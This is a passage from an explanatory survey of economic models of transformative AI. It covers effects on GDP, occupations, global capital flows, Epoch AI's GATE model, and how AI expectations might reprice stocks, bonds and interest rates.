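Replacing this capital as it wears out permanently raises investment from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP. That leaves a smaller share of GDP for consumption, so the GDP gain is nearly twice the benefit to households. Labour's share of income also falls from 60.0% to 52.4%. Together with the rise in GDP, this implies that total wages grow by about 13% and capital income by about 54%, though much of the extra capital income pays for replacing worn-out equipment.

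AI also needs inputs, which Lennox and Dixon model as a fixed bundle. Imported machinery makes up 35% of the bundle's cost, computer services 30%, internet and telecoms 21%, and electricity about 13%. The electricity industry's value added grows by about 45%, and about 13 percentage points of that come from firms' use of AI. The bundle sells at cost, so no AI company earns monopoly profits in the model. They leave a fuller treatment of AI supply to later work.

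### Where the workers go

Workers without AI lose tasks equivalent to about 11 million full jobs, in a workforce of 17.3 million, but most of those tasks go to workers using AI in the same kinds of occupation. Net movement between the eight major occupational groups is only about 290,000 people, or 1.7% of the workforce. Clerical and administrative work loses 187,000, while technicians and trades gain 124,000. Changes across the 97 detailed occupations range from −22% to +13%. For comparison, in the decade to 2024, seven Australian occupations shrank by more than 15% and twenty-one grew by more than half.

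Real wages rise in almost every occupation, with the largest gains in blue-collar work. Keyboard operators are among the few whose wages fall slightly. Inequality between occupations barely changes. Lennox and Dixon suggest that the shift of income to owners of capital may matter more, which seems right given the figures above.

Changes in how firms do tasks reduce the need for labour by the equivalent of 4.7 million workers, and growth in output adds back exactly 4.7 million because the modellers fixed total employment. The small net job changes are therefore not evidence that the economy can absorb the shock.

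The results also depend on the elasticities. Lennox and Dixon report that changing two of them, between tasks and between capital and tasks, moves the GDP gain by only 2.6 points. But they try only values from 0.25 to 0.75, all below 1, and hold the elasticity between consumer products at 0.9. Their test covers the size of the gain, so it cannot show whether jobs would flow the other way. Only trade has elasticities well above 1 in this model, with 4 for most exports, which is partly why mining and manufacturing gain workers while education, health and retail lose them.

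### The few tasks that AI transforms

The GDP gain is much more sensitive to the tail of the Fréchet distribution. In nine alternative simulations, Lennox and Dixon get gains of 18.3% to 45.9%. Lowering α from 7 to 3, which fattens the tail, more than doubles the gain.

A modeller can't determine α from the exposure scores, which set how many tasks AI can speed up but not how much faster the best cases become. With the average augmentation score, AI at least doubles a worker's output on 0.8% of tasks if α is 7, on 3% if α is 5 and on 12% if α is 3, and all three values fit the scores equally well. The experiments on writing and coding don't determine α either, because they measured average savings, whereas α depends on how rare extreme savings are.

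The link between the two kinds of speed-up mostly affects who has to adjust. Firms automate 4.9% of tasks when the link is stronger (θ = 5) and 12.5% when it is weaker (θ = 5/3). Under the weaker link, clerical workers lose less than the larger GDP gain alone would suggest. Lennox and Dixon caution that nobody has systematically checked the language models' task ratings against actual adoption, and that their model leaves out new tasks and faster innovation.

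### Competing for the world's capital

A single-country model can assume that extra capital comes from abroad, but if every country wants more capital at once, someone has to save more to supply it. Benzell and Ye (2024) examine this case in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, using a global model with 17 regions and over 450 parameters. People in the model belong to three skill groups and live for up to 100 years, working and saving when young and spending their savings when old. Capital moves freely between regions, and every region makes the same single product.

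Benzell and Ye represent AI as a new production method that uses more capital. Capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060, ten times the recent pace. Each year, firms in each region choose between the new method and the old one, and the new one is profitable only where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. By 2050, US GDP is 71% above its baseline according to the paper's summary, or 75% according to its results section and conclusion. Benzell and Ye don't explain the difference. Global GDP hardly changes. China cannot profitably switch until 2046. Interest rates rise sharply, and growth slows in the regions that don't switch, because investors move their money elsewhere.

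A newer version of the model is in Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. It uses the United Nations' 2024 population projections and brings the 60% capital share forward to 2050. Its results for that year are:

| 2050 | Without transformative AI | With transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP (trillions of 2017 dollars) | 46.0 | 87.5 |
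| Chinese GDP | 61.9 | 51.2 |
| Sub-Saharan African GDP | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| World GDP | 321.7 | 328.1 |
| World interest rate | 2.8% | 7.4% |

US output is $41.5 trillion higher than it would have been without AI, but world output is only $6.4 trillion higher, so the rest of the world produces about $35 trillion less. By 2100 the world has built up enough capital for global output to be 23% higher. China, which has adopted AI by then, produces 39% more than its baseline, while sub-Saharan Africa, which never adopts it, produces 23% less.

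Very little of the American boom comes from AI making production more efficient. The model's productivity gain is based on a study of French factories, in which output from the same inputs rose by 0.3% for each extra percentage point in capital's share, so a 26-point rise gives a gain of about 8%. Most of the rest of the 90% gain comes from capital flowing into the United States. The result therefore depends heavily on capital moving freely across borders at one world interest rate, which governments competing over AI might not allow. It also depends on the assumption of Cobb-Douglas production, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1.

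Interest rates rise because firms want more capital and households, which in this model know the whole future in advance, save less because they expect to be richer. The size of the shock also matters. Using an earlier version of the model, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues found in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* that automation had only a small effect on world interest rates in their baseline.

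Transformative AI also strains pensions, because many governments fund them by taxing wages, which become a smaller share of income. By 2100 the US payroll tax rate reaches 37.5%, against 28.2% without transformative AI, even though the total tax burden falls from 47.0% to 25.9% of income. Without benefit cuts, Western Europe would need combined tax rates on labour close to or above 100%. A study of one industry, or of one country's labour market, would not reveal this second-order effect. Benzell and Ye encountered the problem in 2024, when they considered raising capital's share to 90% or more. Some regions that had not adopted the new technology could not afford their planned welfare payments, so the most extreme scenarios needed new assumptions about government.

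### Trade and the countries that catch up

AI could also make trade cheaper, for example by translating documents and speeding up customs paperwork. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Through the looking glass*, included this effect in a model of many countries and industries built at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the model, AI services take over tasks from labour, which raises productivity, and trade costs fall. In the most favourable of their four scenarios, after 15 years world GDP is 13.2% higher and trade volumes are 35% higher than they would otherwise have been.

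The GDP figure depends heavily on the assumed productivity shock. According to the WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), the modellers start from Aghion and Bunel's projection for the United States and vary it by occupation and country. That projection of 0.68 percentage points a year compounds to almost 11% over 15 years, whereas Acemoglu's estimate would give about 1%. The model is more useful for estimating how the gain spreads. GDP gains range only from 12.0% to 13.2% across the scenarios shown in the WTO presentation, so how far poorer countries catch up makes little difference to the world total, though it can matter a great deal to those countries.

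The evidence that AI will lower trade costs is weaker. In a survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, nearly 90% of firms already using AI reported benefits in their trading activities. This supports the direction of the effect, but these firms chose to adopt AI, and the survey doesn't show how far costs will fall for everyone else. *The long-run impact of digitalization on trade patterns* (Bekkers, Kalachyhin and Teh, 2025) reports an earlier simulation that combined AI with four other digital trends, including online sales and changes in data policy, so its totals don't measure the effect of AI alone.

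These models give different results for which workers gain, largely because their builders made different assumptions about whose work AI does. In the WTO simulations, the pay gap between skilled and less skilled workers narrows. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, a low-skilled American (one in the bottom 76% of earners) born in 2020 is 49% better off than without the faster automation. When they assume instead that AI strongly favours the highly skilled, every low-skilled American born before 2060 is worse off.

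### What closure rules out in advance

In Benzell and Ye's model, as in the Australian one, anyone who wants a job at the going wage can have one, so there is no involuntary unemployment. Unlike the Australian model, it lets total employment change, because people choose how much to work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead has displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations, so its model can calculate unemployment. In its modest scenario for 2026 to 2030, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. Modellers whose CGE model has no job search can still rerun it with the real wage fixed instead of employment, to see how many jobs would disappear if pay did not adjust.

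Fixing the rate of return rules out a spike in interest rates and makes capital unrealistically easy to get. Suppose that capital earns 40% of income, must return 8% a year to cover 3% interest and 5% depreciation, and substitutes for labour with an elasticity of 0.5. One extra point on the interest rate then lowers long-run output by about 4%, and the 4.6 extra points in the 2026 global model would lower it by about 17%. That model's shock is much larger than the one Lennox and Dixon study, so it would be wrong to subtract 17% from their result. But even a rise of two points would cancel more than a quarter of their GDP gain. They acknowledge that global saving may not rise enough to support the investment they project. They also fix Australia's trade balance as a share of GDP, so Australians must finance the boom by saving more rather than by running a larger trade deficit.

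Like other static CGE models, the Australian one leaves out the path between its two end states. The two-sector economy shows how much that path can matter. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and nobody can change industry for several years. Office output doubles, goods output stays the same, and the price of office services drops to a quarter of the price of goods. Office workers produce twice as much as before but earn half as much as goods workers. In real terms, their pay falls by 11%, while goods workers' pay rises by 78%. Once workers can move, everyone earns 37% more than at the start. A comparison of end states would include only this 37% gain.

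Such a comparison also leaves out the consumption people give up to build the extra capital. In Lennox and Dixon's results, investment and the capital stock both rise by about half, and the 16.2% welfare gain doesn't account for that lost consumption.

To project the economy's path over time, a modeller has to decide what people expect about the future. Recursive dynamic models solve one year at a time, carrying the capital stock forward, and investors in them respond to current conditions. The World Bank's MANAGE, a single-country CGE model its economists use mainly for energy and climate questions, works this way. The global model of Benzell and colleagues assumes instead that everyone has perfect foresight. Its households start saving less before the AI boom arrives, which pushes interest rates up early. Investors who looked only at current returns would keep saving until the boom was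 under way, so the same shock could produce a different path for interest rates under each assumption.

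## Linking AI development and the economy in one model

The models in the previous section take AI progress as given and calculate how the economy responds. But developing AI costs money, and a richer economy can spend more on it. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates AI progress and economic growth together. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025, and anyone can change its settings on the group's website. Like the climate model DICE, GATE has one world economy and one planner. It has three modules, for AI development, automation and the wider economy, which feed into one another in a loop (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025).

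### Turning money into computing power

GATE measures AI resources as effective compute:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of calculations the world's AI chips can do in a year. S is software efficiency, or how much each calculation achieves relative to 2025. Doubling both quadruples effective compute.

The planner can spend on chips, on research into better chips, or on research into better software. In 2025 a dollar bought enough hardware for about 10^18 calculations a year. A better chip design helps only the chips that factories make afterwards, while better software improves every chip already in use. Software efficiency follows this equation:

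growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes the starting growth rate match recent progress, about 70% a year. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of S slows progress by 20%, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Chip efficiency follows the same kind of equation, and progress in both software and chip efficiency slows further as they approach assumed technical limits.

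Buying many chips quickly raises their price, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Suppose the planner buys chips equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in one year. With the default settings, the cost is the normal price multiplied by

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x

Adding 10% to the stock of chips costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs 10 times. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The power of 4 is a judgement, since Erdil and colleagues had no direct estimate and expected chip supply to be much harder to expand than other investment. Such parameters are worth checking by hand, because Epoch AI writes in its documentation that spending an amount equal to the whole ordinary capital stock in one year wastes about 70% of the money, but the equation gives a loss of about 27%.

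### Turning computing power into automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training AI models and running them. Training makes AI capable of more tasks. GATE adds up all past training compute, and this total never wears out, although chips lose 30% of their capacity a year. Running a model for longer can make up for less training. By default, a hundred times more running compute has the same effect as ten times more training compute, and this can extend a model's reach at most about 300-fold.

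The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until training compute, including that extension, reaches a little under 10^31 calculations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 100% at about 3 × 10^36. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it mainly from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

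Running compute determines how much work AI does on each task. GATE counts this in digital workers:

digital workers on a task = compute running the task ÷ compute needed to match one person

Matching a person takes 10^15 calculations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. At 2025 prices, the chips for this cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. If a task needs a model with ten times more training than the best one available, running it costs a hundred times more.

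### Turning automated tasks into output

Output depends on combined labour T and ordinary capital K:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

A is total factor productivity, which GATE holds constant. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, but the default leaves it out. T combines the labour on all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the number of people and digital workers on task i. The parameter ρ sets how much a shortage of labour on one task holds back the rest. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so tasks are complements. Erdil and colleagues took this value from the middle of a published range of 0.45 to 0.87. However, those estimates measure how easily American firms substitute capital for labour, whereas GATE uses them for substitution between tasks.

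Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour on a fraction f of tasks. If displaced workers move to the other tasks, T rises by a factor of (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ). If they cannot move, T rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ). The table shows both factors for the default ρ and for −5, the strongest complementarity users can choose.

| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stuck | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stuck |
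|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 346 | 35 | 16 | 1.6 |

If workers can move freely between tasks, the bottleneck is much weaker, because the whole workforce moves to the tasks that AI cannot do. Even if tasks were perfect complements, automating 90% of them would then raise T tenfold.

The same formula gives a rough version of GATE's growth projection. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30% and workers move freely, T rises by 89%. If ordinary capital stays fixed, output rises by 51%, or 23% a year over two years.

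### The planner and the optional add-ons

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. As in DICE, the planner maximises welfare with perfect foresight, here discounting future utility by 5% a year. It therefore knows from the start what full automation will be worth and how much compute it will take.

The computer starts with a guess at all these decisions for 160 years, repeatedly adjusts them to raise welfare, and reports the first 80 years. The search can stop at a solution that is not the best. Erdil and colleagues check for this by solving a much simpler version of the problem, which should never give higher welfare than the full one. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

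Three optional add-ons make the projections more conservative. The first makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, to represent companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third stops workers from moving to other tasks.

### What the model projects

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, call this far too aggressive to be plausible. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated roughly 50–70%. They had expected bottlenecks to delay such growth for longer. With all three add-ons switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about the peak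 rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

That last result is less informative than it seems. In Potlogea and Ho's uncertainty add-on, the planner believes there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30%, but in every run AI can eventually do all tasks. Their run with all three add-ons also leaves ρ at −0.65. The table suggests that a stronger complementarity would slow growth far more when workers cannot move than when they can.

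Epoch AI presents these figures as forecasts conditional on the assumptions, not as its own predictions. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

### The $25 trillion gap

In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), those four companies spent a record $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. Counts differ, partly because companies define capital spending differently. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives a Bloomberg figure of $359 billion for the same four firms. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a total of nearly $500 billion, including Oracle and new finance leases.

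GATE's figure is therefore 50 to 70 times what the largest technology firms spent. The comparison is imperfect, because some of their $410 billion had nothing to do with AI and other companies also invested in AI. But even if the world total had been three times the $410 billion, GATE's figure would still be about 20 times as large.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's willingness to spend to the size of the potential gain. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to the owners of AI after full automation, so it could be worth spending trillions to get there sooner. This argument fits a private investor better than a planner, because pay that moves from workers to the owners of AI is a return to the owners, but the world as a whole gains only from the extra output.

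They also consider why real investors spend so much less. Companies may capture only a small part of AI's benefits, but adding this to the model barely changes investment in the first year. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still about 40 times what the four companies spent. Other possible reasons include fear of regulation or heavy taxes, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and caution or conformity. They write that GATE may also be wrong in ways investors can see. Still, they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

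I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶w̶e̶a̶k̶ ̶e̶v̶i̶d̶e̶n̶c̶e̶.̶

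## Projecting how stocks, bonds and interest rates would reprice

Real investors spend far less on AI than GATE's planner would. Their expectations also affect share and bond prices, which are usually what a pension fund or insurer most wants to know about when it orders an AI projection.

A CGE solution provides only part of what an analyst needs to project asset prices. It includes what capital earns in a given year, but a share's price depends on what the share will pay in every later year, how soon, how reliably and to whom. Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia, for instance, has no AI profits that a share price could reflect.

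### What a claim on output is worth

Suppose a share entitles its owner to a fixed slice of the whole economy's output every year. Output grows at a steady rate g, and nothing is uncertain. Buyers discount later income at the rate given by the Ramsey rule, δ + ηg, but the income itself grows by g a year, so only the difference between the two reduces its value:

price ÷ yearly income = 1 / (δ + (η − 1)g)

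With impatience (δ) at 1%, the price as a multiple of yearly income is:

| η | Growth of 2% | Growth of 5% | Growth of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 125 | 200 | no finite price |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 29 | 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 17 | 6 |

Faster growth raises the later payments, but it also makes buyers value each dollar of them less, because they expect to be richer. At η = 1 the two effects cancel. At η = 2 the second effect is stronger, so news that growth will be 5% instead of 2% immediately halves the price. The price then grows faster than before, but takes 23 years to catch up with its old path.

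Economists do not agree on which row to use. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that macroeconomists often set η above 1, while economists who study asset prices typically set it below 1. The two conventions give opposite answers about shares. (One sentence in the 2023 draft has the condition backwards, but its example is right: an estimate from mortgage data implies an η of about 10, at which faster growth cuts share prices sharply.)

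Timing matters as much as η. If buyers learn that growth will rise to 5% in ten years, the multiple at η = 2 falls from 33 to 21. An immediate rise to 3.8% would also lower it to 21, so an observer couldn't tell from the price alone which growth path buyers expected.

Real shares are claims on particular companies, and today's companies may not collect the gains. Chow and colleagues point out that the winner may be a private company, that a government may nationalise it, and that shares are worth nothing if AI kills everyone. Even if none of this happens, a change in how output is divided can affect share prices more than a change in how fast it grows. If the profits of listed companies doubled as a share of output just as growth rose from 2% to 5%, their share prices at η = 2 would not change.

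An analyst also can't simply discount today's profits at a projected interest rate, because whatever moved the rate may have moved profits too. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, estimate that only 35% of the fall in US interest rates was a pure change in discounting, and that only this part passed directly through to share prices.

The example also leaves out risk, whose effect on price depends on the buyer. If AI has a 10% chance of displacing most workers, a security that pays $100 in that event and nothing otherwise pays $10 on average. With η at 2, a worker whose consumption would halve in that event values each extra dollar at four times its usual worth, and so would pay up to $40 for the security. The owner of a private AI company, whose consumption would double, would pay no more than $2.50.

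*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds a model on this idea. In the model, most people cannot buy private AI capital, so they buy listed AI shares as the nearest thing to insurance, which raises their price. High prices for AI companies might then reflect fear of displacement as well as hope of profit. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest.

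### Whether interest rates should already be high

Government bonds avoid many of these complications because their payments don't depend on which company wins. Chow and colleagues therefore look for expectations of transformative AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule, the prospect of much faster growth raises these rates. So does the prospect of AI killing everyone, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, as would a one-point increase in people's impatience.

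Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use η = 1 and δ = 1% as their benchmark. The real rate is then 2% if growth is 1% a year and 31% if growth is 30%, their definition of a good outcome from transformative AI. They first published the argument in a forum post in January 2023. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

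That choice is too stark, because a long-term bond yield responds weakly to a chance of explosive growth. (The yield is the yearly return from buying the bond today and holding it to the end, and it falls when the price rises.) Suppose investors see an 80% chance that growth stays at 2% and a 20% chance that it jumps at once to 30%. Average expected growth is 7.6%, for which the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 8.6%. But a bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth almost nothing to people who have become very rich, so its price today comes almost entirely from the 80% case. With the benchmark values, the 30-year yield rises from 3.0% to only 3.7%, and the ten-year yield rises from 3.0% to 5.1%. A 20% chance of extinction gives nearly the same numbers. Low long-term yields are therefore good evidence against near-certainty that AI will transform the economy soon, but much weaker evidence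 against a one-in-five chance.

Chow and colleagues also tested whether rates follow expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from many countries. Their estimates imply that a one-point rise in expected long-run growth goes with a rise of 0.2 to 1 points in the real rate, about 0.5 on average. The direction supports their argument. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, and forecasts of ordinary growth are weak evidence of how savers would behave if growth reached 30%. If 0.5 is taken literally as an estimate of η, the rate in an AI boom would be about 16% instead of 31%, and faster growth would raise share prices.

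The argument fails in some cases even if everyone expects the boom. Chow and colleagues mention people who care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, because a boom that lifts everyone equally changes nothing for them. They also cite Philip Trammell's work on new goods. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich people become. Nicholas Decker similarly argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that better goods make future money more useful, so rates could even fall.

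Informed investors may also be unable to correct a mistaken market. Someone who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors change their minds before AI arrives, because afterwards that person would be either dead or so rich that the winnings would matter little. Informed investors could instead spend more now, but millions of people would have to do so to move the world interest rate. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

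### What bond yields did when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on ageing, government debt and much else, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines changes in rates around AI model releases. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, and measures US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap, and the study uses a regression to separate the effect of one release from the next.

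Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that they should have risen if investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth or extinction.

To test whether this result was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same. With a shorter window of 15 trading days either side, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this large about 4% of the time. With the 30-day window, the figure is 13%. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time relative to the release dates, gives 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

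The evidence is stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts moved around them. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.7% and 4%, and did not change significantly around the other 13.

The revision was also a partial test on new data, because Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version used only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields fell again in 2025 around the releases that brought forecasts forward, although there were too few such releases that year for a precise estimate.

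The fall in yields is much harder to interpret. In a model where everyone shares equally in the economy's risks, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.5 points off growth, which is most of what a rich economy normally achieves, or 2.9 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. That chance must have been at least 2.9% to fall so far, so investors in November 2022, before most had heard of ChatGPT, would have had to see about a 45% chance of an extreme outcome within twenty years.

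Neither is believable, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. They also show that a change in extreme risk cannot fully explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one are equally worthless after an extinction, so a change in that risk alone would move both prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, however, long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones.

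The other reading is that investors did expect faster growth, but something else pushed yields down. One possible explanation is that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. There is little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no clear pattern around the releases. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up money for a long time. If so, only the other half reflects lower expected interest rates. The remaining explanations all involve unequal ownership.

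Even with more data, an event study like this one would measure only how yields changed around a release, not how much AI was already in the price. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because of leaks (outside testers often had early access) or unrelated news. One pair of models appeared four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

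Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, moved consistently around the releases. It is strange that AI news would move Treasury bonds but not Nvidia's shares. This doesn't refute the bond finding, since shares are noisier than bonds and the effects of growth and discounting can cancel out, as in the price-income example. But it is a reason to treat the finding as tentative.

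### When only some people own the machines

Caleb Maresca of New York University has built two models of how interest rates change when people expect AI to take over their work. Rates rise sharply in one and collapse in the other.

In the earlier model, from Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI will one day replace all human labour and the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns on that day:

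household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ

At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour. At λ = 4 it gets 46% more. Every household therefore wants more capital before AI arrives. But the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so when all households save more, none gets a larger share and all have consumed less in the meantime, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Holding bonds doesn't entitle a household to any AI labour, so bonds have to pay a much higher return to compete with capital. One-year interest rates reach 10–16%, against about 3% without this competition for AI labour.

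The later paper instead assumes that people who live on their wages cannot buy risky assets, according to a passage quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. In the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium, the extra yearly return that investors require on shares, rises from 6% to over 20%.

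The Ramsey rule shows how this reverses the result. In an economy with δ = 1% and η = 2, where consumption grows by 11% a year, the interest rate would be 1% + 2 × 11%, or 23%, if everyone shared in the growth. Now suppose that workers account for 40% of consumption and that AI is eroding their pay, so they expect to consume 0.5% less each year. The owners' consumption must then be growing by almost 19%. Workers try to protect themselves by saving, and the only thing they can buy is safe debt. They are content to hold it at an interest rate of 1% + 2 × (−0.5%), or zero, even though average consumption is still growing by 11%.

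The near-zero rate depends on something limiting how much the owners borrow at 0% to invest at 20%, because unlimited borrowing would bid the rate back up. Lenders may cap their borrowing, or the shares may be so risky that nobody wants to hold many of them with borrowed money. The size of the equity premium suggests how much risk the second explanation requires. An analyst who adopts the near-zero rate should ask whether real AI investors face such limits, given how heavily technology companies now borrow to build data centres.

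Shares are not expensive here, even though low interest rates usually go with expensive shares. If investors require shares to return more than 20% a year, a share whose dividend grows by 11% a year sells for at most 11 times that dividend.

Published projections of the safe rate differ mostly because of such assumptions:

| Model | Who can own the capital that gains | Safe rate without transformative AI | Safe rate with it |
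|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues' benchmark | Everyone, equally | 2% | 31%, while growth is 30% |
| Maresca, 2025 model | Everyone, and wealth at the time AI arrives decides the shares | About 3% | 10–16%, before AI arrives |
| Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye | Anyone who saves, in any region | 2.8% | 7.4%, in 2050 |
| Maresca, 2026 model | Not people who depend on wages | Not stated in the abstract | Near 0%, while growth is 11% |

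Maresca says his two results "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The 2026 model also projects only a small fall in bond yields at every maturity, even when AI spreads quickly. Andrews and Farboodi observed roughly the same pattern, so their result is as consistent with investors expecting a very unequal boom as with investors expecting no boom.

### Booms that change what they were betting on

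All of these models treat the future of AI as given and ask what prices follow from it. High prices can also change that future, because a company with expensive shares can cheaply raise money to build data centres. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, which he revised in July 2026, models this case. His workers own no assets, and his capital owners enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

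ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is their impatience, W their wealth and θ the strength of their taste for wealth.

The economy can settle in two different states, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ρ is 5% and capital loses 5% of its value a year. In an economy with little capital, θW is 0.25 and the interest rate is 4%, so a dollar of capital must earn 9 cents a year for anyone to hold it. With six times the wealth, θW is 1.5 and the interest rate is 2%, so a dollar of capital needs to earn only 7 cents.

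Capital normally earns less as more of it is added, which would stop the economy from reaching the state with more capital. But AI capital does the work of people, so it adds to labour as well as to capital. Earnings therefore level off, say at 8 cents per dollar of capital, and stay there until AI runs short of power or data. Between the two states is a threshold at which the interest rate is 3% and capital must earn exactly 8 cents. Below it, capital earns less than it needs to and the economy slips back to the state with less capital. Above it, investment keeps itself going until the economy reaches the state with more.

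The economy crosses the threshold from below only if investors temporarily overestimate returns. When they do, share prices rise, companies invest more, and the extra borrowing raises interest rates. When returns disappoint, investors correct their beliefs and share prices fall. If the economy has already crossed the threshold by then, the capital stays and wages end up higher than before, while labour's share of income and the interest rate end up lower. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to where it began. In both cases, the capital owners who paid for the boom take the loss.

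Caballero's model explains how AI could raise interest rates for some years and then lower them, and there is some evidence of the first phase. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that data-centre investment is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. However, Caballero's graphs use illustrative numbers, and he does not estimate where the threshold lies in the real economy. Without that estimate, or a way to predict when investors will lose confidence, the model cannot be used to predict which of its two states the present boom will end in. It does imply that even a successful boom would end with share valuations back where they started, because the price of capital relative to its replacement cost is the same in both states.

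*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2026) models how a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, can cause a stock market bubble without anyone holding mistaken beliefs. In the model, the knowledge the technology creates benefits some inputs to production more than others, so parts of the economy grow at different rates and share prices grow faster than dividends. Shares then trade above the value of all the dividends they will ever pay, even though everyone knows the bubble will burst.

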